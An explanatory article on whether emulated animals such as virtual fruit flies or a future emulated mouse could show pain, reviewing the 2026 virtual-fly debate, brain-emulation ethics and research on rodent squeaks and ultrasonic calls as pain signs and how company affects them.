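# Social and vocal signs of pain in emulated animals

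## What is an emulated animal, and why look for social signs of pain in it?

An emulated animal is a computer model that reproduces the activity of a particular nervous system, based on measurements of its structure. Its builders usually connect the model to a simulated body in a simulated world. Most progress so far has been on small animals: a roundworm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly. As of December 2026, no one has emulated a mammal. If someone does, people will ask whether it can be in pain, and they will probably look for the signs they already rely on in rats, mice, monkeys and apes, such as squeaks, flinches and scratching. Some of these signs depend on other animals of the same species. An emulated mouse may well have no other mice around it, so its silence could mean either that it isn't in pain or only that no other mouse is there to hear it.

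### The parts of an emulated animal

The central part of an emulated animal is a model of its nervous system, made of simulated neurons. Researchers copy the connections between these neurons from a connectome, a map of which neuron connects to which. They make the map by slicing a preserved brain very thinly, imaging the slices and tracing every cell through them. The animal's simulated body has joints, weight and points of contact, and runs on a physics engine of the kind robotics researchers use. The world around the body contains surfaces, food, smells and possibly other animals. Interfaces link the nervous system model to the body by turning events at the body, such as sugar on a foot, into activity in particular sensory neurons, and activity in other neurons into movement.

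The interfaces strongly affect whether an emulated animal can detect an injury or show signs of pain. If a mouse's simulated body has no larynx, or no one has worked out which neurons should drive it, the mouse cannot squeak, whatever happens in its brain. If no one has linked pressure on the simulated tail to the neurons that detect injury, a pinch won't activate them.

Such a model is an emulation because of how it produces its behaviour. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, take their definitions from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target for the same inputs, by any means, while an emulation does so by running the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biological detail. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. It can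 write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent an answer. An emulation of the diarist's brain would either have the memory or report that it had none. An emulation can still be inaccurate, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity that researchers have to measure against the living brain.

A trained controller, by contrast, is a network optimised to make a simulated body move like a real animal, whether or not it copies a brain. Researchers at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia built one for a virtual fly. According to Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*, they used data on how real flies walk and fly to train an artificial network to mimic the motions, then let the network move the body. If such a network were trained on recordings of injured mice, the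 simulated mouse would limp, and it might also squeak if the recordings had sound. It would do this because the training rewarded resemblance, so an observer could not learn from the behaviour whether anything hurt.

### Flies in 2026, and plans for a mouse

A public dispute in March 2026 centered on the difference between an emulation and a trained controller. Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, released a video of a virtual fly walking to food, stopping to groom and then eating. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the fly "a real uploaded animal" and said it had "91% behavior accuracy", without saying what the figure measured.

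Eon Systems published its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), two days later. The brain is a model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, with about 140,000 neurons and roughly 50 million synaptic connections. The neurons are of a very simple type called leaky integrate-and-fire. Each one adds up its inputs, loses charge over time, and fires when it reaches a threshold. The body, NeuroMechFly, has 87 joints and comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly. Brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, and "virtual dust" activates touch neurons in the antennae. The brain model then runs for one step, and software reads the activity of a few output neurons. DNa01 and DNa02 set the steering, oDN1 sets forward speed, and a motor neuron called MN9 extends the mouthparts. Trained controllers turn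 the walking and steering signals into leg movements, which change the fly's position and therefore what it senses.

Eon claims less in its account than in its announcement. The team chose the mappings between brain and body by hand, "somewhat arbitrarily". The visual system has little influence on what the fly does. Hunger, arousal, hormones and learning are largely absent. Eon describes inputs for taste, smell, touch and vision, but none for injury.

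Critics objected to the trained controllers. The Carboncopies Foundation itself promotes brain emulation, but its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) mainly objects that a body already trained to walk will turn almost any signal into a step, so the video cannot show whether the brain model works. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* argues that a script with three rules (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. Within weeks, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington had made a simulated fly body walk using a model of a worm's nervous system, as reported in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Shiu, who is now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy".

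The critics are right about the video. Their criticism is less of a problem for the underlying brain model, which Shiu's group had tested without a body and which correctly identified neurons for feeding and grooming. But the part they criticised matters to anyone who wants to read pain from behaviour, because an engineer could wire a "squeak" routine to one neuron as easily as Eon's team wired up grooming, and the squeak would sound equally convincing whether the rest of the brain model was right or wrong.

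Six months later, on 3 September 2026, Google and Janelia published a better map, which shows the wiring of a male fly's whole central nervous system. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. It covers more than 166,000 neurons and, according to Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome*, includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. Eon's fly had no nerve cord, which is one reason it needed controllers that could already walk.

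Hobbyists connected the map to video games within days. TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026) covered those who had it play Doom, and others connected it to Minecraft, the rhythm game Beat Saber, or a robot. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) examined the code he could find and concluded that most of these projects do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly makes little use of what it sees, and its developer admitted that it had overlearned a single track. Other projects trained a flexible network on top of the connectome, so the connectome itself contributes very little.

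Emulating a mouse is much further off. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, which would mean early 2028. By late 2025, the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain was one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The piece is unusually valuable because researchers had also recorded its activity while the mouse watched video clips (Princeton University, 2025). Zanichelli and colleagues describe efforts under way to map ten cubic millimetres, or 2–3% of the brain.

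Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a path to a complete map of the mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. An earlier projection was up to 17 years. Kenneth Hayworth, a connectomics researcher who wants mind uploading to succeed, thinks a decade or more is likely, according to a statement that a commenter copied to Hacker News. Even five years would miss Eon's deadline, and an emulation needs more than a map, which leaves out the strength of each synapse and most of the chemistry.

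Computing power is the smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain of simplified neurons would need one to two terabytes of memory, several times what a single top graphics processor holds. A second emulated mouse would double that requirement. A laboratory that wanted a companion for its first mouse would therefore have reason to use a scripted one, a simulated animal that follows programmed rules and has no emulated brain.

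### Should anyone assume that an emulation can suffer?

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014), a philosopher with a background in computational neuroscience, proposed a principle of analogy for judging how people treat virtual animals. This was long before a virtual fly existed. He wrote that people should assume an emulation could have "the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge, 2026). By this principle, if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he said that in practice this means giving the animals virtual painkillers or leaving the pain system out of the model.

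On his blog, aleph.se, he writes that nobody understands consciousness or agrees on which beings matter morally, so even a person with firm views should hedge. He does not argue that emulations feel anything, but he distrusts the easy conclusion that they cannot suffer. Programmers who know how they built a simulation easily assume they know everything about it, and a research group that decides its models cannot suffer avoids extra work and awkward discussions.

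The principle covers how to treat an emulated mouse in the state that a living mouse is in when it feels pain, but not how to recognise that state. A laboratory with virtual painkillers has to know when to give them, and one that has deleted the pain system has to check that the deletion worked. Sandberg suggests asking emulated humans, but a mouse cannot answer, so the observer needs other signs. Reading the emulation's neurons directly would help, since all of them are exposed, but researchers must first establish which patterns of activity go with pain, and in living animals that work relies heavily on behaviour.

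Mineault takes the opposite view of current models. He writes that "virtual fly brains are not conscious", in reply to online worries that people were torturing the fly. His technical points partly support him. In the simplest of these models, every neuron has identical properties, and the strength of a connection is the number of synapses multiplied by one constant for the whole brain. But Andregg told a reporter that his team thinks its fly is "conscious in a limited sense" (TechYes, *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*, 2026), though he had said in his own announcement that nobody knows what its experience is.

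Present evidence favours Mineault's view. Only the behaviour of these flies might suggest that they feel anything, and the trained controllers account for much of that behaviour. The models also lack most of the slow chemical signalling and synaptic changes that make an injury keep hurting in a mammal. These points don't weaken Sandberg's proposal, though, which matters most for models that reproduce an animal well. No such model of a mouse exists yet, and it would be best to work out how one would show distress before anyone builds it.

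### Pain and its indicators

Nociception is the nervous system's detection and processing of harmful stimuli. Specialised nerve endings called nociceptors respond when heat, pressure or chemicals reach a level that could damage tissue. Pain, as the International Association for the Study of Pain defines it, is an experience that feels bad both as a sensation and as an emotion, and that accompanies real or possible damage to the body or resembles an experience that does. Either can occur without the other. A patient's nociceptors still fire when a surgeon cuts under general anaesthesia, and a rat will pull its paw away from heat even after an injury has cut its spinal cord off from its brain. A person may also feel pain in a leg that is no longer there.

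An emulated mouse could certainly have the equivalent of nociception, given the right receptors and wiring. Under Sandberg's principle, we assume that it could also have pain. Behaviour can show, at best, that the emulation is in the state that accompanies pain in the living animal, and inferring pain from that state depends on the principle.

A pain indicator is anything observable that is more common in animals that are in pain than in animals that are not. Two numbers describe how good it is: sensitivity, the share of animals in pain that show it, and specificity, the share of pain-free animals that do not. Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher handles 100 mice with a sore paw and 100 healthy ones, each with a cage mate nearby. Sixty of the sore mice and ten of the healthy ones squeak, so sensitivity is 60% and specificity is 90%. A sore mouse is six times as likely to squeak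 as a healthy one, and this figure is called the likelihood ratio. The ratio for silence is 40% to 90%, or about 0.44, so silence is moderate evidence against pain.

Suppose the researcher then tests the same mice alone, and only twelve of the sore ones and two of the healthy ones squeak. The likelihood ratio of a squeak is still six, but the ratio for silence has risen to 0.90, which makes silence almost useless as evidence. A sign's sensitivity and specificity therefore depend on the setting, including whether other animals are present.

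Real figures are harder to get than invented ones, because no one can directly observe which mice are in pain. Researchers compare animals that have had a procedure known to hurt people with animals that have not, then check whether a painkiller removes the sign. The painkiller check can mislead, because a drug that makes a mouse drowsy will also make it quieter.

Biologists also distinguish signals from cues, usually following the definition by John Maynard Smith and David Harper. A signal is an act or structure that evolved because of its effect on others, who in turn evolved to respond to it. A cue informs others but did not evolve to do so. A chick's begging call is a signal to its parent. A limp is a cue because the animal is only keeping weight off a sore leg, and it gains nothing when a watching wolf notices. Evolution can make a signal depend on who is listening, because signalling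 without a receiver takes effort and may attract predators. A limp needs no audience, although some animals will hide one when a rival is watching. Many signs of pain are hard to classify. A squeak might startle an attacker, summon help, or simply result from a frightened animal forcing air through its throat.

### Three ways a sign can depend on company

An animal may show signs of pain only when others are present. A toddler who falls, for example, may cry only after seeing a parent, while one who falls alone may get up quietly with just as bad a bruise. Researchers call this an audience effect. Where one exists, silence in a solitary animal is weak evidence that it is comfortable.

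A sign of one animal's pain may also appear in a second animal, much as a parent often winces when their child gets an injection. In rodents, an uninjured bystander that spends time near an animal in pain can itself become more sensitive to painful stimuli, which researchers call the social transfer of pain. This sign cannot occur when an animal is alone, however much pain it is in, and an observer will miss it unless they also check the bystander.

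Other signs appear whether an animal is alone or in company, but their rate and meaning vary with the group. Someone who rubs their neck throughout a tense meeting is probably uneasy about the people there, but if they rub it just as often at home alone, they more likely have a stiff neck. Scratching in monkeys poses a similar problem. An observer can count a solitary monkey's scratches, but the baseline for judging whether the count is high comes from monkeys that live in groups.

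## Do rats and mice call when they are in pain?

Rats and mice squeak audibly when something suddenly hurts them. But a rat in lasting pain, such as from an inflamed paw, may make no sound that people can hear, so since the 1990s researchers have used ultrasonic microphones to look for calls that would reveal this pain. Some groups have recorded more calls from rodents in pain, some have recorded fewer, and some have found no change.

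### How the larynx makes a squeak and a whistle

A squeak comes from the vocal folds, which vibrate as air passes between them, much as they do in human speech. An ultrasonic vocalization is a whistle. Sound travels faster in light gases, which changes the pitch of a whistle but has little effect on the pitch of vibrating folds. *Ultrasonic Vocalizations Emission across Development in Rats* describes early evidence from experiments by Laurence Roberts in the 1970s. When rats breathed light gases, the pitch of their ultrasonic calls changed dramatically, but the pitch of their audible calls did not.

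Biologists later disagreed about what the air strikes to make the whistle. One proposal was that it strikes a small ridge above the vocal folds while the folds are held open. Håkansson, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aerodynamics and motor control of ultrasonic vocalizations for social communication*, removed the larynges of rats and mice and blew air through them. All ten rat larynges whistled with the folds closed, at 25 to 61 kHz, but only one whistled with the folds open. The team then disabled the ridge by filling the pouch beside it with a small aluminium ball. Six of seven rat larynges and all six mouse larynges still whistled.

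Håkansson and colleagues conclude that air squeezes through a gap behind the closed vocal folds and forms a jet, which hits the inner wall of the larynx less than a millimetre away. Sound waves from the impact travel back up the jet and keep its ripples regular, which produces a steady tone. In a simulation of one rat's larynx, the jet moved at 36.5 metres per second, about a tenth of the speed of sound. The pitch rises with the jet's speed and falls with its length, so the call depends on the breathing muscles, the muscles of the larynx and the shape of the larynx. The builders of an emulated brain would have to model this airflow to hear a call, or choose their own rule for turning the brain's commands to those muscles into sound.

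### How the brain starts a call

According to *Biological Functions of Rat Ultrasonic Vocalizations, Arousal Mechanisms, and Call Initiation* (Brudzynski, 2021), two groups of brainstem neurons start the ultrasonic calls of adult rats. Neurons in the laterodorsal tegmental nucleus release acetylcholine across the hypothalamus and nearby regions, which leads to 22-kHz calls. Neurons in the ventral tegmental area release dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, which leads to 50-kHz calls.

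Most of the evidence comes from injections into rats' brains. Drugs that mimic acetylcholine made the rats freeze, crouch and give 22-kHz calls. Higher doses produced more calls, and atropine, which blocks some acetylcholine receptors, counteracted the effect. Dopamine-like drugs made rats run about and give 50-kHz calls, and a dopamine blocker counteracted that effect. Injections of noradrenaline, serotonin, nicotine or orexin changed the rate of calls already under way but did not start any.

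In this scheme, no call is specific to pain. Pain can raise or lower the number of ultrasonic calls only by affecting a system for anxiety or a system for pleasure, and many other things affect both systems.

The brain controls squeaks and ultrasonic calls partly separately. *Hidden in plain sound* (Keesom, Leuner and colleagues, 2025) reports that in mice, different sets of neurons in the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region, trigger the two sounds. Both sets act through the nucleus retroambiguus, a hindbrain area that influences the larynx and breathing. Silencing the neurons there that are active during ultrasonic calls stopped mice from making either sound, but stimulating the same neurons produced only ultrasonic calls. *Production of Mouse Ultrasonic Vocalizations and Distress Calls* (Ziobro, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also reports that patterns of recent activity in the nucleus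 retroambiguus differed depending on which sound the mice had made. A brain model could therefore reproduce one of these sounds correctly but not the other.

### The calls of adult rats

Researchers sort the ultrasonic calls of rats mainly by pitch and length.

| Call | Frequency | Length | Typical circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long 22-kHz call | 18–32 kHz | 300 ms to about 3 s | A predator nearby, electric shocks, sudden noise |
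| Short 22-kHz call | 18–32 kHz | Under 300 ms | Drug withdrawal, but also healthy rats left alone |
| 50-kHz call | 35–80 kHz | 10–150 ms | Play, mating, expectation of food or another reward |
| 44-kHz call | Mostly 32–52 kHz | Over 150 ms | Repeated electric shocks |

The long 22-kHz call is an alarm. A rat that has detected a cat repeats it and may continue for about half an hour after the cat has left. Rats that hear it freeze or run for their burrows. Rats also give the call when an unfamiliar person handles them or a puff of air startles them, and males give it when a barrier keeps them from a female.

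Brudzynski argues that these situations all involve anxiety, by which he means a lasting response to a threat that the rat cannot locate or predict. A rat calls while the cat is some way off, but once the cat is about to strike, the rat either falls silent or squeals at it. He adds that 22-kHz calls do not directly signal pain. A rat in pain may give them because it is anxious, but a painful stimulus can also stop a rat from calling.

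Researchers identified the 44-kHz call only recently. In *Male rats emit aversive 44-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations during prolonged Pavlovian fear conditioning*, Olszyński, Polowy and colleagues recorded male rats while teaching them to expect electric shocks to the feet. Some of the rats gave long, flat calls like the 22-kHz alarm, but at about 44 kHz. Of 46 rats that received ten shocks, 41 gave long 22-kHz calls, and 32 of those also gave 44-kHz calls. The 44-kHz calls made up about 1% of all calls after the first shock and 19% after the ninth, and three rats gave almost no other calls for a time. The rats tended to freeze while giving 44-kHz calls.

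These calls fall in the same frequency range as the 50-kHz calls that rats make when they play, so anyone who sorts recordings by pitch alone will count them as signs of pleasure. Older studies often sorted by pitch alone. Olszyński and colleagues separated the two almost perfectly by also requiring these calls to last at least 150 ms.

### Calls in response to a pinch

Squeaks track acute pain closely. In *Predictability and heritability of individual differences in fear learning*, researchers recorded the sounds rats made during foot shocks of up to one milliamp. Loudness rose almost linearly with the strength of the shock, so they used it to measure how strongly each rat reacted.

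Pain laboratories use the same principle to study injuries. Presto, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Fear Extinction-Based Inter-Individual and Sex Differences*, let a rat settle in a small chamber for half an hour, then squeezed its arthritic knee or nerve-injured paw for ten seconds with forceps that measure force. A computer added up the length of its audible calls and its ultrasonic calls near 25 kHz over the next minute. Healthy rats also call if squeezed hard enough, but injured rats call at a lower force. *Hmgb1 Silencing in the Amygdala Inhibits Pain-Related Behaviors in a Rat Model* describes a normally harmless squeeze of 100 grams that is enough to make a rat with nerve damage call, and uses 500 grams as the painful squeeze.

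This method works because the experimenter controls the cause of the call, which comes straight after a squeeze of known force in a chamber with no rival, mate or predator. But it measures tenderness. A rat that calls when someone squeezes its paw may or may not hurt when nobody is touching it, which is what its carers usually want to know.

Ultrasonic calls may reveal no more about acute pain in mice than the calls people can already hear. Williams, Riskin and Mott (2008), in *Ultrasonic Sound as an Indicator of Acute Pain in Laboratory Mice*, recorded mice during painful procedures such as cutting the tip of the tail for genetic testing. According to Jirkof, Rudeck and Lewejohann (2019), in *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare*, the ultrasonic calls added no information to the audible ones.

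### Fewer calls in lasting pain

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What do ultrasound vocalizations really mean in rats*, made one of the broadest comparisons of calling in undisturbed rats. They used five standard ways of causing pain:

- bee venom injected into a hind paw
- formalin, a solution of formaldehyde, injected into a hind paw
- acetic acid injected into the abdomen
- complete Freund's adjuvant, which causes lasting inflammation, injected into a hind paw
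- spared nerve injury, in which a surgeon cuts two branches of the nerve to the leg and leaves a third intact

The team recorded the first three groups immediately after the injection. They recorded separate groups half an hour and 24 hours after the adjuvant, and 14 and 30 days after the nerve surgery. Each of the seven groups had eight male rats. These rats and eight untreated males each spent 30 minutes alone and untouched in a soundproof chamber. Other rats went in as pairs, but pairing made no difference to the number of calls.

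The rats in pain made fewer 22-kHz and 50-kHz calls and spent less total time on each type, whether the pain was new or weeks old and whether it came from inflammation, a damaged nerve or the gut. The main exception was the group recorded 30 days after nerve surgery, whose 50-kHz calls stayed near normal.

Drugs that relieve pain prevented or reversed the drop in calls. When the researchers injected lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, into the paw before the bee venom or the adjuvant, the rats kept calling at their normal level. In rats with nerve injuries, gabapentin and amitriptyline, which doctors prescribe for nerve pain, restored both kinds of call. None of these drugs changed the number of calls in rats without the painful injections or nerve injuries.

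This is better evidence than painkiller tests often provide, because the drugs made the rats call more, which drowsiness cannot explain. Lidocaine numbs only the area around the injection, so the fall in calling must have depended on signals from the injured paw. The result for amitriptyline is less clear, because the drug is also an antidepressant and may have restored the calls by improving the rats' mood.

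The fall in both types of call is hard to reconcile with the idea that 22-kHz calls mean distress and 50-kHz calls mean pleasure, since pain should then have increased 22-kHz calls and reduced only 50-kHz calls. But nearly all the 22-kHz calls in this experiment were short, and healthy rats made many of them while nothing bad was happening. Yu and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat short 22-kHz calls as alarms. Many earlier studies did not say whether the calls they counted were short or long.

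Healthy rats called most in their first five minutes in the chamber, when the difference between them and the rats in pain was also largest. Pain may therefore have mainly suppressed the burst of calling that comes with exploring a new place. Yu and colleagues compare their rats to human patients, who talk and move less when they are in pain but cry out if someone presses on the injury. The comparison fits both their results and those of the squeeze tests.

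### Long calls from five rats in 56

The long 22-kHz call, the alarm, is the one that people would most expect from a suffering rat. Only five of the 56 rats in pain gave any during their half-hour, or about 9%. One had received acetic acid, two had received the adjuvant and two had nerve injuries. No rat that had received bee venom or formalin gave a long call. (Yu and colleagues report a lower figure, 5.68%, because they divide by all 88 males in the experiment, including the untreated rats and those in pairs.)

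With only eight untreated males recorded alone, the experiment cannot show that the long call is a sure sign of pain, or even a weak one. Five of the 64 lone males gave the call, and all five were in pain. But 56 of the 64 were in pain, so even if the call had nothing to do with pain, all five callers would come from the pain groups about half the time.

An observer who relied on long calls would miss most rats in pain. Ninety-one per cent of the rats in pain gave no long call, and none of the untreated rats did either, so the likelihood ratio for the absence of a call is about 0.91. If the observer initially put the chance that a rat was in pain at 50%, half an hour without a long call should lower that estimate only to 48%.

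### Studies that found more calling

Other researchers have found the opposite of Yu and colleagues' results. Brudzynski cites experiments in which rats with chronic arthritis gave more 22-kHz calls than healthy rats, and morphine reduced calls that followed painful stimuli. He takes the extra calls as a sign of the anxiety that goes with lasting pain.

The clearest conflict is over formalin, because laboratories have used much the same injection and obtained different results. Yu and colleagues cite some earlier reports that formalin increases 22-kHz calls in rats and others that it does not affect these calls. Their own rats called less after the injection. Studies of formalin injected into the face have also produced conflicting results for 50-kHz calls.

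*Synergistic Analgesia of Duloxetine and Celecoxib in the Mouse Formalin Test* reports that formalin injected into a hind paw caused mice to make ultrasonic calls, which peaked 10 to 20 minutes later. This timing is odd because rodents usually lick and flinch in two bouts after formalin, and this period falls in the lull between them. Either the mice were suffering most when they looked calmest, or the calls reflected something other than the pain that makes a mouse lick its paw. Duloxetine, an antidepressant that doctors also prescribe for pain, reduced the calls at 30 and 60 milligrams per kilogram but not at 3 or 10. A drug that merely subdued the mice could also have reduced their calls.

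The best-known evidence for pain calls is a 2010 study of mice by Kurejova and colleagues, which examined both nerve injury and cancer pain. They let the mice move freely, recorded them repeatedly over several weeks, and found that nerve injury set off ultrasonic calls. *Preclinical Neuropathic Pain Assessment; the Importance of Translatability and Bidirectional Research*, a 2021 review, suggests that the repeated recordings may explain why the group found an effect when others had not. It also attributes the finding partly to the frequencies the group recorded, 37 and 50 kHz, when most researchers were listening near 22 kHz.

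Gabapentin reduced calling in these mice but increased it in Yu's rats. In both experiments, the drug moved calling back towards the level of healthy animals, which suggests that both teams were measuring a real effect of pain. But rats in pain called less than healthy rats, while mice in pain called more than healthy mice. Healthy rats call often in a new cage, so pain can noticeably reduce their calling. After several weeks of recordings, healthy mice may have grown used to the procedure and fallen quiet, which would make any calls caused by pain easier to detect. This is a guess, since the experiments also differed in species and equipment, but recording both species before and after they get used to the same chamber would test it.

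Even if that explanation is right, it cannot account for all the conflicting formalin results, some of which come from the same species and body part. Yu and colleagues say the reasons for the discrepancies are unclear, but suspect differences in how long each group recorded and what it counted. Venkatraman, Bretl and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Induced Ultrasonic Vocalization in Laboratory Rats and Mice*, raise a similar concern about stress research, where the strain of animal, the type of stress and the method used to elicit calls can all distort the results.

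### Why mice are harder to read

The division between 22-kHz and 50-kHz calls in rats is imperfect, but it gives an observer a starting point. Mice have no such division. Jirkof and colleagues reviewed the methods for judging how laboratory rodents feel and found no frequency or pattern of mouse calls that clearly separates bad states from good ones. They report that researchers have used ultrasonic calls to show that rats suffer when carbon dioxide slowly fills their cage, a common way of killing them. But researchers who tested inhaled agents for killing mice could detect no call that indicated a negative state.

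Many of a mouse's ultrasonic calls are related to courtship. A male with a female may make 90 to 210 of these calls a minute, so a recording from a mixed-sex cage will contain many calls unrelated to injury. He may call less when he is ill or sore, but he also calls less within moments if the female squeaks at him.

The squeak is the more promising sound because mice squeak when something hurts them. Its base pitch is 3 to 4 kHz, with many overtones, well within human hearing. But Keesom and colleagues show that mice also squeak in many other situations. Females squeak during most meetings with males, often while fending them off and sometimes while mating. Males squeak when they lose fights, and both sexes may squeak at a rat. Some of these squeaks may well come from pain, because the loser of a fight often gets bitten, but others come before any contact that could hurt.

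Squeaks may differ from one situation to another. Some sound rough and noisy because the vocal folds vibrate irregularly, and in females this roughness changes with the reproductive cycle. No one has yet found distinct types of squeak, let alone one that mice make only when in pain, but few people have looked. Keesom and colleagues counted 504 papers on the calls of adult mice, and 410 of them dealt only with ultrasound. This gap matters for emulation because Eon Systems plans to emulate a mouse as its first mammal.

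### What a call can indicate

If an animal squeaks right after being touched, and stops doing so once the spot is numbed, that is good evidence that the touch hurt. A squeak from a crowded cage is much weaker evidence of pain. A long 22-kHz call strongly suggests that a rat is anxious, but it doesn't show why, because a wound, the smell of a cat or a missed dose of morphine can each cause it.

An observer can interpret the rate of calling only by comparing it with a baseline for the same strain, in the same chamber and after the same time to settle in. If the rate differs from that baseline and a local anaesthetic removes the difference, this supports other evidence of pain. Yu and colleagues suggest using the rate of calling in this way, as a secondary measure in drug trials. Without a baseline, an observer cannot say whether to worry about a rise or a fall in calling. No one has found an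 ultrasonic call that rodents give only when they are in pain, and a quiet rodent may be comfortable or in too much pain to call.

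## Do rodents call less when no other animal is present?

Rodents sometimes call less when they are alone. Rats that see or smell a cat call more in company than alone, but company has not increased the calls of rats that expect an electric shock. These experiments were about fear, and much less is known about pain. Adult mice make many of their ultrasonic calls only when another mouse, or at least its smell, is present, but pups call because they are alone.

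### Three experiments on frightened rats

In 1991, Blanchard and colleagues showed a cat to laboratory rats living in groups of three males and two females, each group with an open area connected to burrows. The rats fled into the burrows and gave calls of 18 to 24 kHz while the cat was there and for 30 minutes after it left. Single rats hardly called when they met the cat in an open area of similar size. Single rats that had a chamber to escape into did not call at all, so a hiding place was not enough to make a rat call. Wöhr and Schwarting, in *Ultrasonic vocalizations as a tool for research on emotion and motivation*, credit Blanchard's group with proposing that 22-kHz calls warn other rats.

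The same two researchers had tested this idea with shocks instead of a cat. Wöhr and Schwarting (2008), in *Ultrasonic calling during fear conditioning in the rat*, taught rats to expect shocks in one of three situations: alone, beside an anaesthetised rat, or beside an active one. They predicted that rats would call more with a companion, but the rats called no more and, if anything, slightly less. The calls had similar characteristics in all three situations. The anaesthetised rat was a useful control because it provided the presence and smell of a companion but could not call, so every call in that situation came from the rat being tested.

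A third experiment used cat fur. In *Conspecific presence facilitates 22-kHz ultrasonic calls in male rats* (2025), 90 young male rats entered a chamber 80 centimetres long with a small hide box at one end. Seventeen went in alone, and the rest went in as 14 pairs and 15 trios of cagemates. Each rat or group spent 20 minutes there on three successive days. The chamber held no fur on the first day. On the second, the researchers added a gram of cat fur warmed to a cat's body temperature. On the third, they put in an empty dish to test whether the rats had come to fear the chamber itself.

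The fur, but not the empty dish, made the rats hide and give 22-kHz calls, especially in pairs and trios. The fur also suppressed 50-kHz calls, which recovered faster in trios. The researchers counted any call of 18 to 32 kHz that lasted more than 100 milliseconds, so their totals may include some of the short calls that Yu and colleagues recorded from healthy rats with nothing to fear. Including those calls would make the counts less accurate but could not easily explain why the fur increased them.

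### Counting the calls and finding the caller

In an invented example, a lone rat makes 100 calls in 20 minutes and a group of three makes 300. The rats in the group average 100 calls each, the same as the lone rat, so company has had no effect. If the group had made 600 calls, the average would be 200, and company might have doubled the calling. The cat-fur data list the number of rats beside each count so that analysts can calculate calls per rat.

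An average can still mislead, because one rat may have made all 300 calls while the other two were silent. Counting the groups that called at all is more misleading, because a larger group is more likely to include a caller even if company has no effect on calling. Fendt, Brosch and colleagues (2018), in *Predator odour but not TMT induces 22-kHz ultrasonic vocalizations in rats*, put 19 male rats one at a time into a bare cage with a sample of lion urine, and four of them gave 22-kHz calls. If every rat had the same 21% chance of calling when housed with others, at least one rat would call in 38% of pairs, 51% of trios and 69% of groups of five, the size Blanchard's team used.

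Researchers often cannot count each rat's calls separately with a single microphone, because it records a call's pitch, length and loudness but not its direction. Two rats of the same age and strain sound very similar, and a faint call may come from a quiet rat nearby or a loud one facing away. Video may not help if the rats are sitting still together in a hide box. Software may also count two overlapping calls as one.

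The cat-fur study recorded up to three rats at a time with one microphone. Missing some overlapping calls would make groups seem quieter than they were, so it cannot explain why more calls were recorded when rats were together. But nobody can tell from such recordings whether every rat called more or one rat in each group made most of the calls.

Sometimes the rats' behaviour helps to identify the caller. In *Experience Modulates Vicarious Freezing in Rats*, one rat of each pair received shocks while the other watched. The more the shocked rats froze, the more calls the microphone picked up (a correlation of 0.60). The link with the watchers' freezing was weaker (0.25) and could have been chance, so the researchers inferred that the shocked rats made most of the calls. However, 86% of pairs called when the watcher had previously been shocked itself, compared with 45% when it had not. The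 experienced watchers may have called too, or their reaction may have made the shocked rats call more. *Relaying Aversive Ultrasonic Alarm Calls Depends on Previous Experience* describes a similar setup in which some calls overlapped, which shows that both rats were calling.

Researchers can locate a caller with several microphones by comparing when the sound reaches each one. They can instead anaesthetise the companion, as Wöhr and Schwarting did, but then they can't measure any effect of the companion listening and responding.

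### Why the experiments disagree

The most likely reason is the kind of threat. Lone rats seldom call when they smell a predator but often call when they receive shocks. In *Sounding the Alarm*, Laine, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) gave 134 rats seven shocks each, with each rat in its own sound-insulated chamber under a microphone. The table compares their results with those of Fendt and colleagues, who tested only males.

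| What the lone rat faced | Males that gave 22-kHz calls | Females that gave 22-kHz calls |
|---|---|---|
| Fox urine | 1 of 19 (5%) | – |
| Lion urine | 4 of 19 (21%) | – |
| Shocks of 0.3 milliamps | 12 of 21 (57%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Shocks of 0.5 milliamps | 26 of 33 (79%) | 15 of 33 (45%) |
| Shocks of 1 milliamp | 12 of 13 (92%) | 12 of 14 (86%) |

Nearly every lone rat calls after strong shocks, so a companion cannot add many callers. About four in five lone rats stay silent when they smell a lion, so a companion could add many more. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the shocked rats could still have called more often in company, and Wöhr and Schwarting's rats did not. The danger of calling may also matter. Fendt and colleagues point out that cats, dogs and foxes can hear 22-kHz calls. A lone rat that calls near a cat therefore risks giving itself away and has nobody to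 warn, while silence does not protect a rat from a shock. To test this, one laboratory would have to expose both lone and grouped rats to both threats.

The burrow is a less likely explanation. The rats exposed to cat fur had only a box to hide in and still called more when other rats were present, so an audience effect does not require a burrow system. Blanchard's comparison leaves some doubt, though, because the grouped rats were at home when the cat appeared and the lone rats were not.

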